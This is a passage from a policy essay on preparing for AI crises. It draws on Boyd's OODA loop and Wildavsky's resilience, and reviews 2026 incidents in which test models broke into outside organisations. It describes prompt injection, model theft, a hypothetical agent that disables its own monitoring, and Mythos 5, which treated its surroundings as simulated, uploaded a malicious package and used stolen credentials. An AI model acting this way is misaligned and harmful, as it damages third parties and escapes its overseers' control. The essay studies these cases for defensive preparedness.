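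The case is much stronger evidence about the week between the meeting and the first approved test. Regulators could act that fast because lawmakers had decided years earlier who could approve what, and on what evidence. So speed and planning can't be separated in this case either.

### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky offered a way to decide how much to prepare for particular dangers. He distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. A town is anticipating when it builds a flood wall. It builds resilience by keeping savings, boats and trained volunteers, which it can use after a flood, a fire or something nobody thought of.

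Wildavsky recommended anticipation when people can predict a danger and know a remedy that works without doing much harm. He thought most vaccines met this test. If either condition fails, he favoured relying more on resilience, and if both fail, relying on it almost entirely. Every society faces far more possible dangers than real ones, so one that tries to prevent them all will spend most of its money guarding against events that would never happen and have less left for those that do.

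The obvious objection is that resilience requires surviving the first disaster. Learning from mistakes works well when they are small and reversible, but poorly when a danger could destroy the town, even if that danger is hard to predict. Wildavsky replied that preventive measures create risks of their own. This is often true, but it is a reason to compare the two sets of risks, not to assume that waiting is safer.

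His distinction is also less sharp in practice than it sounds. South Korean officials could predict another dangerous respiratory infection, though not the specific virus of 2019, and they knew that finding and isolating patients would probably help. So they prepared for that type of emergency, with laws and laboratories that would be useful against many different viruses. Zap's bank credit was even more general, since money can cover almost any shortfall.

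The United Kingdom came second in the 2019 index, but its planners had prepared mainly for influenza. The government had spent hundreds of millions of pounds on antiviral drugs that were useless against the coronavirus. The same emergency stockpile also held masks and gloves, which were useful, but there were too few of them and some had passed their original expiry dates.

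## How far an AI crisis resembles the contests Boyd studied

An AI crisis can involve an opponent who studies the people trying to stop it, as an enemy commander does, or it can lack such an opponent, as an epidemic does. Parts of Boyd's advice may therefore apply to one AI crisis and be useless in another.

Four kinds of AI crisis are worth comparing with combat: an attack by people using AI, a deployed system acting against its operators' wishes, the theft of a powerful model, and a sudden jump in capability. Four questions matter in each case: is there an opponent with its own OODA loop, can defenders slow that loop, can they reverse early mistakes, and do the people who must respond share an orientation?

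### Four kinds of AI crisis

Criminals who use AI agents to break into hospital computers are close to an enemy in Boyd's sense. The criminals choose the targets and set the ransom, while the agents try one way in after another. To slow them down, an AI company can close the criminals' accounts, and hospitals can disconnect machines or plant fake patient records to waste the agents' time. But if the criminals run a freely available model on their own computers, no company can cut them off. Hospitals can restore files from backups, but they can't undo a missed operation or recall records that the criminals have published. The responders are technicians, police officers and ministries in a dozen countries, and most of them have never worked together.

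A system that acts against its operators' wishes is harder to classify. For example, a bank might tell an AI agent to keep its payment service running, and the agent might switch off the monitoring software because it causes interruptions. The agent's loop is nearly literal, since AI agents are models that use tools repeatedly until they finish a task. But the agent is an opponent only if it reacts to the people trying to stop it, for example by behaving well while they watch. If it would act the same whether or not anyone was watching, it is more like a runaway machine.

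The bank also has an advantage that no Sabre pilot had over a MiG, because it supplies the agent's computers and passwords and can take them away. Cutting off the agent works less well if it has copied itself elsewhere, or if the bank can no longer make payments without it. Restarting an agent after a false alarm is easy, but the bank may not recover money the agent has already sent.

Someone stealing a powerful model has to find its files and copy them out without being noticed, so the thief and the company's security team are in a contest until the copy is complete. After that, nobody can get it back. Copying two terabytes of files over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. If the company had capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, it would take more than 18 days, which would give even a slow security team a chance to stop the theft.

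Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can copy the logic of publicly released models without breaching the Pentagon's systems. They do this through distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Each question can look like ordinary use, so there may be no single event to respond to.

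In the last kind of crisis, a company finishes training a model and finds that the model is far better than expected at, say, finding flaws in power station software. This is an AI crisis only if severe harm is close, perhaps because customers already have access. The company has no opponent to confuse. It can delay a release and change its mind later, but it can't take back a model whose files it has published. It also knows much more about the danger than the people who run the power stations.

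Other companies and governments may still turn a jump in capability into a contest. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, an essay on national strategy, warns that if one power became confident of winning a race for decisive advantage, a rival might see a threat to its existence and strike first. Hurrying to exploit the lead could therefore turn that rival into an opponent. The essay recommends contingency plans for a late switch to cooperation, with defensive systems that each side can verify. It offers no evidence that rivals would agree, but such plans take little effort to prepare.

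The answers below describe typical cases, and an unusual one could differ.

| Crisis | Is there an opponent with a loop? | Can defenders slow it? | Can they reverse early mistakes? | Do responders share an orientation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack by people using AI | Yes | Partly | Often for computers, not for patients or leaked records | Rarely, across organisations and countries |
| System acting against its operators | It has a loop, but is an opponent only if it reacts to them | Usually, by removing its access | A shutdown, yes; its past actions, sometimes | Inside the company, fairly well; outside it, poorly |
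| Theft of a model | Yes, until the copy is out | Before the copy is out, yes; afterwards, hardly | No | Partly, because companies and security services keep secrets |
| Jump in capability | Not at first, though rivals may become one | The company can delay its own release, but not a rival's | A delay, yes; publishing the model's files, no | Poorly, because the company knows far more |

### Where the comparison with combat holds and where it fails

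An AI crisis most resembles the contests Boyd studied when it involves an attack, or a theft that is still in progress. If criminals have stolen administrators' passwords, defenders who change every password an hour before the criminals try to use them are a step ahead, as Boyd recommended. Two of his premises also apply without an opponent: people's picture of the world goes out of date, and large groups need shared understanding to move quickly.

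The comparison is weakest on how an opponent collapses. Boyd expected an enemy who fell behind to hesitate and eventually panic, but software with a false picture of its surroundings may carry on at full speed. Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, worry about this in an army's own systems. They use the term "fragility trap" for a system that cannot recognise an unexpected event but still recommends decisions rapidly.

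Cutting off an AI agent's access is safer than trying to confuse it. The hospital's fake records might waste the agents' time, but an agent that can't tell real records from fake ones might also delete both. The criminals behind the agents can still be discouraged.

Combat is also a poor guide to events that happen only once. An army that loses a battle can study the defeat and do better in the next, but a company cannot undo the theft of its best model, however much it learns.

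### Machine speed

If an agent acts every 10 seconds and a group of officials needs two days to reach a decision, the agent acts 17,280 times before they answer. If the officials work through the night and halve their time, it still acts 8,640 times. Better meetings can't close this gap, which is far wider than the one van Creveld's chess player faced.

Officials have to act before serious damage is done, which often doesn't require them to match the AI agent's speed. If moving stolen files out of the building takes 18 days, responding in two days is fast enough, however quickly the thief's software runs. When the damage takes only minutes, people have to set limits beforehand or let machines make the decision.

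Stock exchanges have experience with automatic limits on trading. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell several per cent within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds, without any official having to decide, and its price then steadied and began to recover. But the rule behind the pause covered only that contract, and some shares kept falling until they traded for a cent.

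*Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026), an article for the Army War College, proposes similar circuit-breakers for war. White thinks AI is turning Boyd's loop into a straight line called "Predict-Act", in which an algorithm forecasts an event and acts as soon as its confidence passes a threshold. Commanders would do most of their work before the fight, by choosing the thresholds and stress-testing the algorithms. White also warns that two sides' algorithms could react to each other and set off a runaway crisis, as the trading programs did.

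Choosing a threshold is hard because real attacks are rare. Suppose a monitoring program checks a million actions a day, of which 10 are malicious. If it catches 99 per cent of the malicious actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and 10 real ones a day. A hospital that shut down its network at every alarm would do itself more harm than most criminals could. If each alarm instead froze one account for 15 minutes, the hospital could probably tolerate the false ones. An automatic response should therefore be easy to undo, unless the danger is so great that a false alarm hardly matters.

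Fixed limits have the same weakness as any predictable drill. An attacker who learns that the program freezes accounts after 50 downloads can stop at 49.

### The case for automating parts of the loop

A machine can weigh several signs at once and respond in seconds, so it is harder to evade than a fixed limit. This is the main argument for delegating decisions to machines, and armed forces have accepted much of it. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) reports that the US Department of Defense wants AI to help it "sense" and "make sense" of events faster than its adversaries. Writers in the Chinese army's official newspaper expect AI to automate the loop for commanding autonomous weapons.

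Some of this is already in use. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, through a system called Maven. According to *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), NATO announced in August 2026 that its own Maven system was fully operational. Adoption shows that commanders expect an advantage, but not how large the advantage is or whether it survives once both sides have the same tools.

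Deciding slowly is also risky. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, point out that a commander who waits to stay in step with events may lose the chance to act. Their essay, published by the US National Defense University, is about contests over what people believe. If officials spend three days perfecting a reply to a false evacuation order, the roads will already be full of people leaving.

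Even Johnson, a critic, accepts that automation generally helps when the information is good and the judgement is fairly predictable. Those conditions hold for blocking a known malicious program, but not for deciding whether to disconnect a country's hospitals from the internet.

### The case against

Johnson argues that orientation in Boyd's loop depends on human experience and culture, which machines lack. Machines' predictions also get worse where data are sparse. There are no records of a nuclear war, or of most kinds of AI crisis, to train a model on, so designers would have to rely on simulations.

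He wrote in 2022 about narrow systems trained on fixed data, and his claims about what machines cannot do have held up poorly. His argument about people remains more convincing. He cites studies in which people deferred more to a machine's judgement as a task became more stressful and hurried, a tendency known as automation bias. Better machines won't remove this tendency, because a machine that is nearly always right gives people even more reason to stop checking.

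Keeping a person in the loop is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears. Johnson repeats the AI researcher Stuart Russell's point that software has power over people when it chooses what they see and doesn't disclose what it left out. An official who has 30 seconds to approve the only option on the screen is barely making a decision. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI may move faster than people can authenticate its military targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

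Johnson also doubts that armies can confine automation to small tactical decisions, because such decisions can have strategic effects. In an AI crisis, one country's defence software might disable a server abroad that appears to be taking part in an attack. If the server belongs to a hospital, the other country may treat the shutdown as an attack.

Speed helps even less when the enemy supplies the information. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), Raghavan and Schneier examine agents that read web pages, emails and documents that anyone may have written. An attacker can hide a sentence in a web page telling the agent to send out its passwords. The agent receives its owner's instructions and the attacker's text through the same channel and may confuse the two, a weakness called prompt injection. Attackers can also corrupt a model's training data months before anyone uses the model, which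 distorts its orientation as well as its observations. They warn that agents that decide in milliseconds can be compromised just as quickly.

They contrast AI agents with Boyd's pilots, whose observations were harder to fake. They describe getting inside an adversary's loop as simply being faster, which leaves out Boyd's advice on deception. That advice applies to AI agents better than his advice on tempo does.

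Raghavan and Schneier conclude that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. They argue this from how language models work and do not test it, and better defences might relax the trade-off. The idea is still useful for dividing up defensive work. A fast agent could have very limited powers, such as freezing an account but never deleting a file or sending a message. A more capable agent could investigate slowly, with people checking its sources. Wen and colleagues ran a similar pair of models side by side, one planning while the other reacted.

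Automation also complicates shared orientation. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) warns of "algorithmic monoculture", in which people who rely on the same models lose the differences in thinking that would let them notice what the models miss. If 12 hospitals and a ministry all ask the same model whether an attack is over, they may receive the same wrong answer and mistake it for 13 independent opinions. Blumentritt's officers ran a similar risk because their training was identical.

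Boyd allowed for a changing world, but Murray and colleagues think AI now changes the surroundings so quickly that a decision can be out of date before anyone carries it out. They want commanders to watch both speed and "temporal synchronization", meaning how well their understanding keeps pace with events. This is close to the idea of being a step ahead or behind, and they propose no way to measure it, so it shares some of the loop's vagueness. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, they propose command systems that keep adjusting human judgement and AI to each other and to events. They are right to stress checking the situation while acting, because faster machines don't help a commander who checks it only at the start of each cycle.

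### How long a picture of AI stays valid

Responders also need an accurate idea of what AI can do, and that idea now seems to go out of date faster. The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

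The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

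METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research, although it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. The redactions may be justified, but they leave governments and other companies with less information than Anthropic has.

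Some public figures support this. In a July note, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR calculated that each researcher's output had therefore more than doubled, assuming a line of code was worth as much as before. That is a big assumption, since AI can produce long-winded code.

AI may have sped up researchers' work much more than it sped up overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress depends on computing power as well as on the better methods researchers find. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour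 must speed up four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, raises the estimate to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find. The equal weighting is a simplifying assumption, and a different weighting would change the answer considerably.

The cause matters to planners because AI that speeds up research can lead to better AI, which may speed up research further. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Well-informed people have already misjudged the pace. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

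Official assessments have struggled too. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). The public statement was consistent with that figure but gave readers little idea how close it was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

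If an assessment of AI's abilities used to stay useful for 12 months, it would last a little over six at 1.9 times the pace and about eight and a half at 1.4 times. An organisation that takes three months to write and approve each assessment used to have nine months to use it. At 1.9 times the pace it would have about three, a fall of nearly two-thirds. Halving the time spent on approval would recover some of that loss without any improvement in forecasting.

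These figures apply to well-specified tasks at one company, and much of what responders need to know goes out of date more slowly. A better model may find a new way into a hospital's computers, but that doesn't change which machines keep patients alive or who can authorize disconnecting the rest.

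## What to prepare for an AI crisis: sensing, standing capacity and plans

People preparing for an AI crisis can invest in sensing, standing capacity or plans. Sensing includes incident reports, tests of what new models can do, and government access to the data AI companies hold about their own systems. Standing capacity includes skilled staff, legal authority, spare computing power and trusted contacts. Plans include playbooks, triggers and exercises. The categories overlap. For example, a law that lets a minister order any dangerous AI system offline is standing capacity, but it is part of a plan if it applies only to attacks on the electricity grid.

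### The case for sensing

Governments are badly placed to notice an AI crisis because private companies control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) from Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs. Chatham House wants companies to widen their emergency channels to officials. In the meantime, it suggests that outsiders watch what AI systems do in public for unusual patterns, much as financial regulators watch a market before they inspect a firm. It admits that this would give only partial visibility.

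TIME reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, wants the British government to be able to compel technology companies to share information in an emergency. METR's study of Anthropic showed that inside access can reveal a lot. The epidemic studies also offer some support for the proposal, since they link early detection to lower mortality.

Sensing achieves little, though, unless reports reach someone who understands them and can act on them. An agency with three analysts and 400 incident reports a week may notice less than one that receives 20 and reads them all.

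### The case for standing capacity

Writing for RAND, Jackson (2026) makes an economic case for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that when a complicated system has tightly linked parts, failures combine in unforeseen ways, so some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices are. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems. In a survey Jackson cites, only one in five firms already using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

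If accidents are normal, a country's net gain from AI is the benefit minus the damage they cause. A country that earns 100 billion dollars a year from AI and loses 40 billion to accidents gains less overall than one that earns 80 billion and loses 10 billion. Jackson concludes that resilience could let a country overtake rivals that built advanced AI first. The futures he describes are hypothetical, and his argument, like Wildavsky's, works best for damage that a country can absorb and repair.

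Legal authority is probably the cheapest kind of standing capacity. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience found that British officials lack emergency powers they would need, such as the power to restrict public access to an AI model. Contacts with outside experts are cheap too. The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, warns that most of the AI developers, data-centre operators and safety experts Australia would need don't know its emergency-management system, and says they should not first encounter the government's coordinating body during a crisis.

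Chatham House looked for lessons in three earlier crises. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had powers, experts and ways of monitoring the banks, so they could act quickly. In the Covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice, and governments mostly improvised separately.

The third case was WannaCry, a malicious program that locked files and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. Private companies led the response with Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre, sharing information informally. By the first evening, an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying an internet domain name.

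Chatham House infers that crisis responses work best when they use institutions, expertise and monitoring that already exist. That is plausible, but three chosen cases can't establish it, for the same reason Boyd's list of campaigns couldn't establish the value of speed. The United States had strong health institutions in 2020 and still did badly against COVID-19. WannaCry also shows the value of leaving skilled people free to investigate, since the researcher bought the domain name without a plan that called for it.

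### The case for prepared plans

Some work, such as writing an emergency guide, takes longer than a crisis lasts, so a government that starts it after the emergency begins will finish too late. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese standards committee had released a draft guide to emergencies at generative AI services by December 2024. It issued the final version in September 2025, at least nine months later.

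International agreements take longer still, so Chatham House wants diplomats to draft them before a crisis. Its precedent is an American-led amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The draft existed years before governments were willing to adopt it at Kigali in 2016. For AI, Chatham House recommends settling the core of an agreement in advance, including the main obligations and how to check compliance, and adding modules later to suit the crisis. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* makes a similar case for contingency plans for cooperation between rival powers, and predicts that they would meet little opposition now because they require no immediate change of policy.

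Kigali is a better precedent for the months after a crisis than for the first three days. Governments still have to sign a finished draft, and they may be busy blaming one another. Chatham House's argument is strong when applied to the rules that could follow a crisis, which are its main interest.

For the first hours of a crisis, responders need a playbook that sets out who leads, whom to call and what to check. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, has called for one that distinguishes failures of safety and reliability, breaches of security and privacy, and malicious use, because each requires different responders. The Future Society also argues that Canada has kept pace with earlier threats by building emergency frameworks before the worst cases occurred. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025)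 makes a similar case about systems that escape their operators' control.

A government without an AI playbook will probably use the one for cyberattacks. The Strategist argues that this would often be a mistake. Cyber specialists look for a system that someone has broken into, altered or disabled. When a chatbot coaches a user through making a biological weapon, nobody has done any of these things to the chatbot. Under the cyber plan, the wrong people would meet and be unsure who was in charge.

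A playbook can also be useful without predicting a specific disaster. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) assumes that researchers don't yet know enough about which capabilities and tendencies make an AI system uncontrollable, so it focuses on where operators have deployed a system, which resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. A list of the AI systems that can move money or open valves is useful whether the trouble comes from a thief, a software fault or the system itself.

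### If-then commitments

Companies have written triggers into their policies. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

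His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about 50,000 dollars and six months, but no deep expertise. A company with such a model would have to make sure that even determined users could not get this advice from it, and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its files.

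People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still accept the commitment, because those who think it is far off expect the commitment to require little more than testing for now. It also gives a company a list of safeguards to build and a reason to start early.

Testing for the trigger is difficult. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which amateurs try to build a real weapon with a model's help, so companies use easier substitutes such as questions about biology. A model may also show more ability when prompted differently or given better tools. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards becoming compulsory when tests suggest that the capability is near.

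He acknowledges that voluntary promises are unlikely to restrain companies that see large commercial opportunities, and that the most important dangers may be ones nobody has thought of. If-then commitments are also meant to prevent disasters, not to respond to them. When harm builds up through many small incidents, he thinks people may do better to notice and react. But he says several dangers call for the same safeguards. Strong security for a model's files, for example, would help against threats that no company has listed.

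In a second article for Carnegie, Karnofsky (2024) recommends releasing risk-management practices early and improving them through use. He treats the plan as something to test and correct, much as Boyd treated a decision as a hypothesis.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is about the promises people would have made in 2020. They might have said that companies should pause if an AI system deceived its developers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done these things or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. Someone could reply that these triggers were badly chosen, since people knew much less about AI in 2020. But triggers can't restrain companies that can always say this afterwards. A company can reduce the problem by stating in advance what evidence would justify changing a trigger and who outside the company must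 agree.

### What people cannot leave until later

AI might become good at managing emergencies, which would be a reason to put off some of this work. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which is about a period in which AI rapidly speeds up technological progress. For instance, they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology that will probably arrive late in that period.

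They think people should start preparing now if a danger will arrive before AI can help with it, or if a chance to act will close. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and advanced AI might not speed this up much. Officials also need time to learn, and a minister who has never thought about AI may not catch up during an emergency.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to sign afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising to share power and resources, whichever of them builds superintelligence first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the total to a 20 per cent chance of all of it.

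They also recommend ordinary administrative work, such as changing procurement rules so that civil servants in sensitive posts can use the best AI models. Building this standing capacity takes time because somebody has to agree on confidentiality terms and train staff.

Because AI improves in small steps, they worry that officials will never agree that something serious has begun. They suggest choosing a trigger in advance, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. That would give people something definite to argue about, but the share automated would be hard to measure because researchers tend to find other work when their routine work disappears.

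### An invented emergency, hour by hour

The following emergency and its figures are invented. AI agents working for a criminal group are breaking into the control computers of a dozen water companies. In 72 hours they will have enough access to stop all the pumps at once.

Engineers at each company see a few odd faults, and 12 hours pass before anyone recognises them as a single attack. Specialists need 24 hours to diagnose how the agents are getting in. Ministries, regulators and the companies then take 48 hours to decide who may order the companies to disconnect the computers and run the pumps by hand. Carrying out the order takes another 12 hours. The total response time is 96 hours, but the pumps stop after 72.

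| Preparation | Recognition | Diagnosis | Settling authority | Action | Total hours | Within 72 hours? | Within 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 | 48 | 12 | 96 | No | No |
| Better sensing | 2 | 24 | 48 | 12 | 86 | No | No |
| Authority settled beforehand | 12 | 24 | 2 | 12 | 50 | Yes | No |
| Better sensing and settled authority | 2 | 24 | 2 | 12 | 40 | Yes | Just |
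| A plan that fits | 12 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 32 | Yes | Yes |

Better sensing saves 10 hours, but the response is still 14 hours late. Settling authority beforehand saves 46 hours and leaves 22 to spare. It would save the same time if the agents were attacking banks or hospitals, provided the law covered those too.

A plan that fits the attack settles authority and also saves more time, because engineers already know which connections to check and crews have practised running the pumps by hand. If the criminals need 72 hours, settled authority alone is enough. If they need only 40, the response finishes eight hours early with the full plan but 10 hours late with settled authority alone.

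Different figures would change the ranking. If recognition took 60 hours instead of 12, the response would take 98 hours with settled authority and 80 even with the fitting plan. The water companies could then succeed only by noticing sooner. People deciding what to buy should therefore find out which of their steps is slowest.

### When the plan does not fit

Suppose the plan assumes that attackers come in through the companies' office networks, but these agents are using a maintenance contractor's software. The responders follow the plan, and after 32 hours they have disconnected the wrong computers. They need another six hours to see that the attack is continuing. They then spend 24 hours on a proper diagnosis, two confirming their authority and 12 acting. The response takes 76 hours in total, four more than they have.

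Without the plan, the same people would have finished in 50 hours. So when the window is 72 hours and authority is already settled, a plan that people follow without checking can only make the outcome worse. Such a plan is worth having when the window is too short for people to work out the answer from scratch.

A quick check removes most of the danger. Suppose the responders spend four hours testing whether the plan's main assumption holds. If it does, they finish in 36 hours, still within the shorter window. If it doesn't, they go back to a full diagnosis and finish in 66 hours, within the longer one. This is a practical use for Dewar's signposts. A good playbook would state on its first page what must be true for it to work and how to check.

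The legal power also has to be broader than the plan. If ministers may order a disconnection only when an attack comes through an office network, an attack by another route leaves responders arguing for another 46 hours over who can act, which raises the total from 66 hours to 112. Chatham House wants emergency powers that switch on automatically under defined conditions, with judicial limits and transparency to prevent misuse. Narrow conditions protect people from government overreach, but they make the power less likely to cover the emergency that happens. One compromise is to define the trigger by the severity of the harm, whatever its cause, and have the power expire after a few days unless a court or parliament renews it.

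### How long recognition took in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The harm was too limited to count as an AI crisis, but the dates show how long the steps can take.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents take place |
| Early July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
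| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirms that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its own records and stops its hacking tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the organisations affected |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 2 August | The European Commission gains enforcement powers over providers of advanced AI |
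| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident |
| 29 September | AI companies and President Trump sign the White House accord |
| 9 October | The EU's technology chief describes the Commission's first formal questions |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations |
| 31 December | White House deadline for internal safety teams and outside auditors |
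| 31 January 2027 | White House deadline for minimum standards for internal controls |

Anthropic was slow to recognise the problem but dealt with it quickly. At least 84 days passed between the earliest incidents and the search for them, which OpenAI's disclosure prompted, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic stopped the tests on the day the search began, and by the next day it had found the three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Nobody had to settle who could order the halt, because the tests were Anthropic's own.

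Anthropic's problem was nearly the reverse of the water companies'. Deciding beforehand who had the authority to act would have saved Anthropic almost no time, while a program that read the logs during the tests might have saved months. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

OpenAI did not act in time on information it had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's internal systems, including credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring tool. More sensors would not have been enough, because the agents had reached part of the equipment meant to detect intruders. Fortune (2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to early July. TechCentral.ie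 reports that OpenAI publicly confirmed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

Both companies' first counts were too low. By the end of July OpenAI had found more affected organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company later widened its search from 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no further incidents.

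Explaining the incidents took longer than finding them. In July Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which a model's aims or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. On 9 September Anthropic published a fuller assessment that judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It also arranged for METR to investigate for eight weeks. OpenAI and two independent research firms published their reports on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*). In a real crisis, responders would have to act while such explanations were still changing.

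A false orientation can survive contrary evidence, as it did in Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models. While planning to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet connection was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and never reconsidered. When automated scanners began installing the package, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

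PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, which was the quickest response in the affair. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, and Mythos 5 had used one security company's stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.

Contacts were also a weak point. Anthropic notified the victims three days after identifying the incidents, with a weekend in between. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published.

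In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. The institute reported this on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A government with its own evaluators, like Britain's, can learn about such behaviour first-hand instead of relying on a company for all its information.

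### The official response

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on advanced models, gained its powers three days after Anthropic's disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes these events, drawing partly on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October, 68 days after the powers took effect, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, gave details of the requests, which covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

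In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission might open formal investigations that month or in January.

Much of this delay is reasonable, because the Commission was not trying to stop an attack in progress, and an investigation that could end in a fine of 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales ought to be careful. The legal uncertainty is more worrying for a future crisis. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Some people familiar with the case think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but legal experts have questioned whether the law covers them. If a model escaped during a test, officials might have to argue about whether the law applied while the model was still running, which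 makes the 48 hours in the invented example look optimistic.

The American response relied on voluntary promises. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, dates the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to 29 September. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

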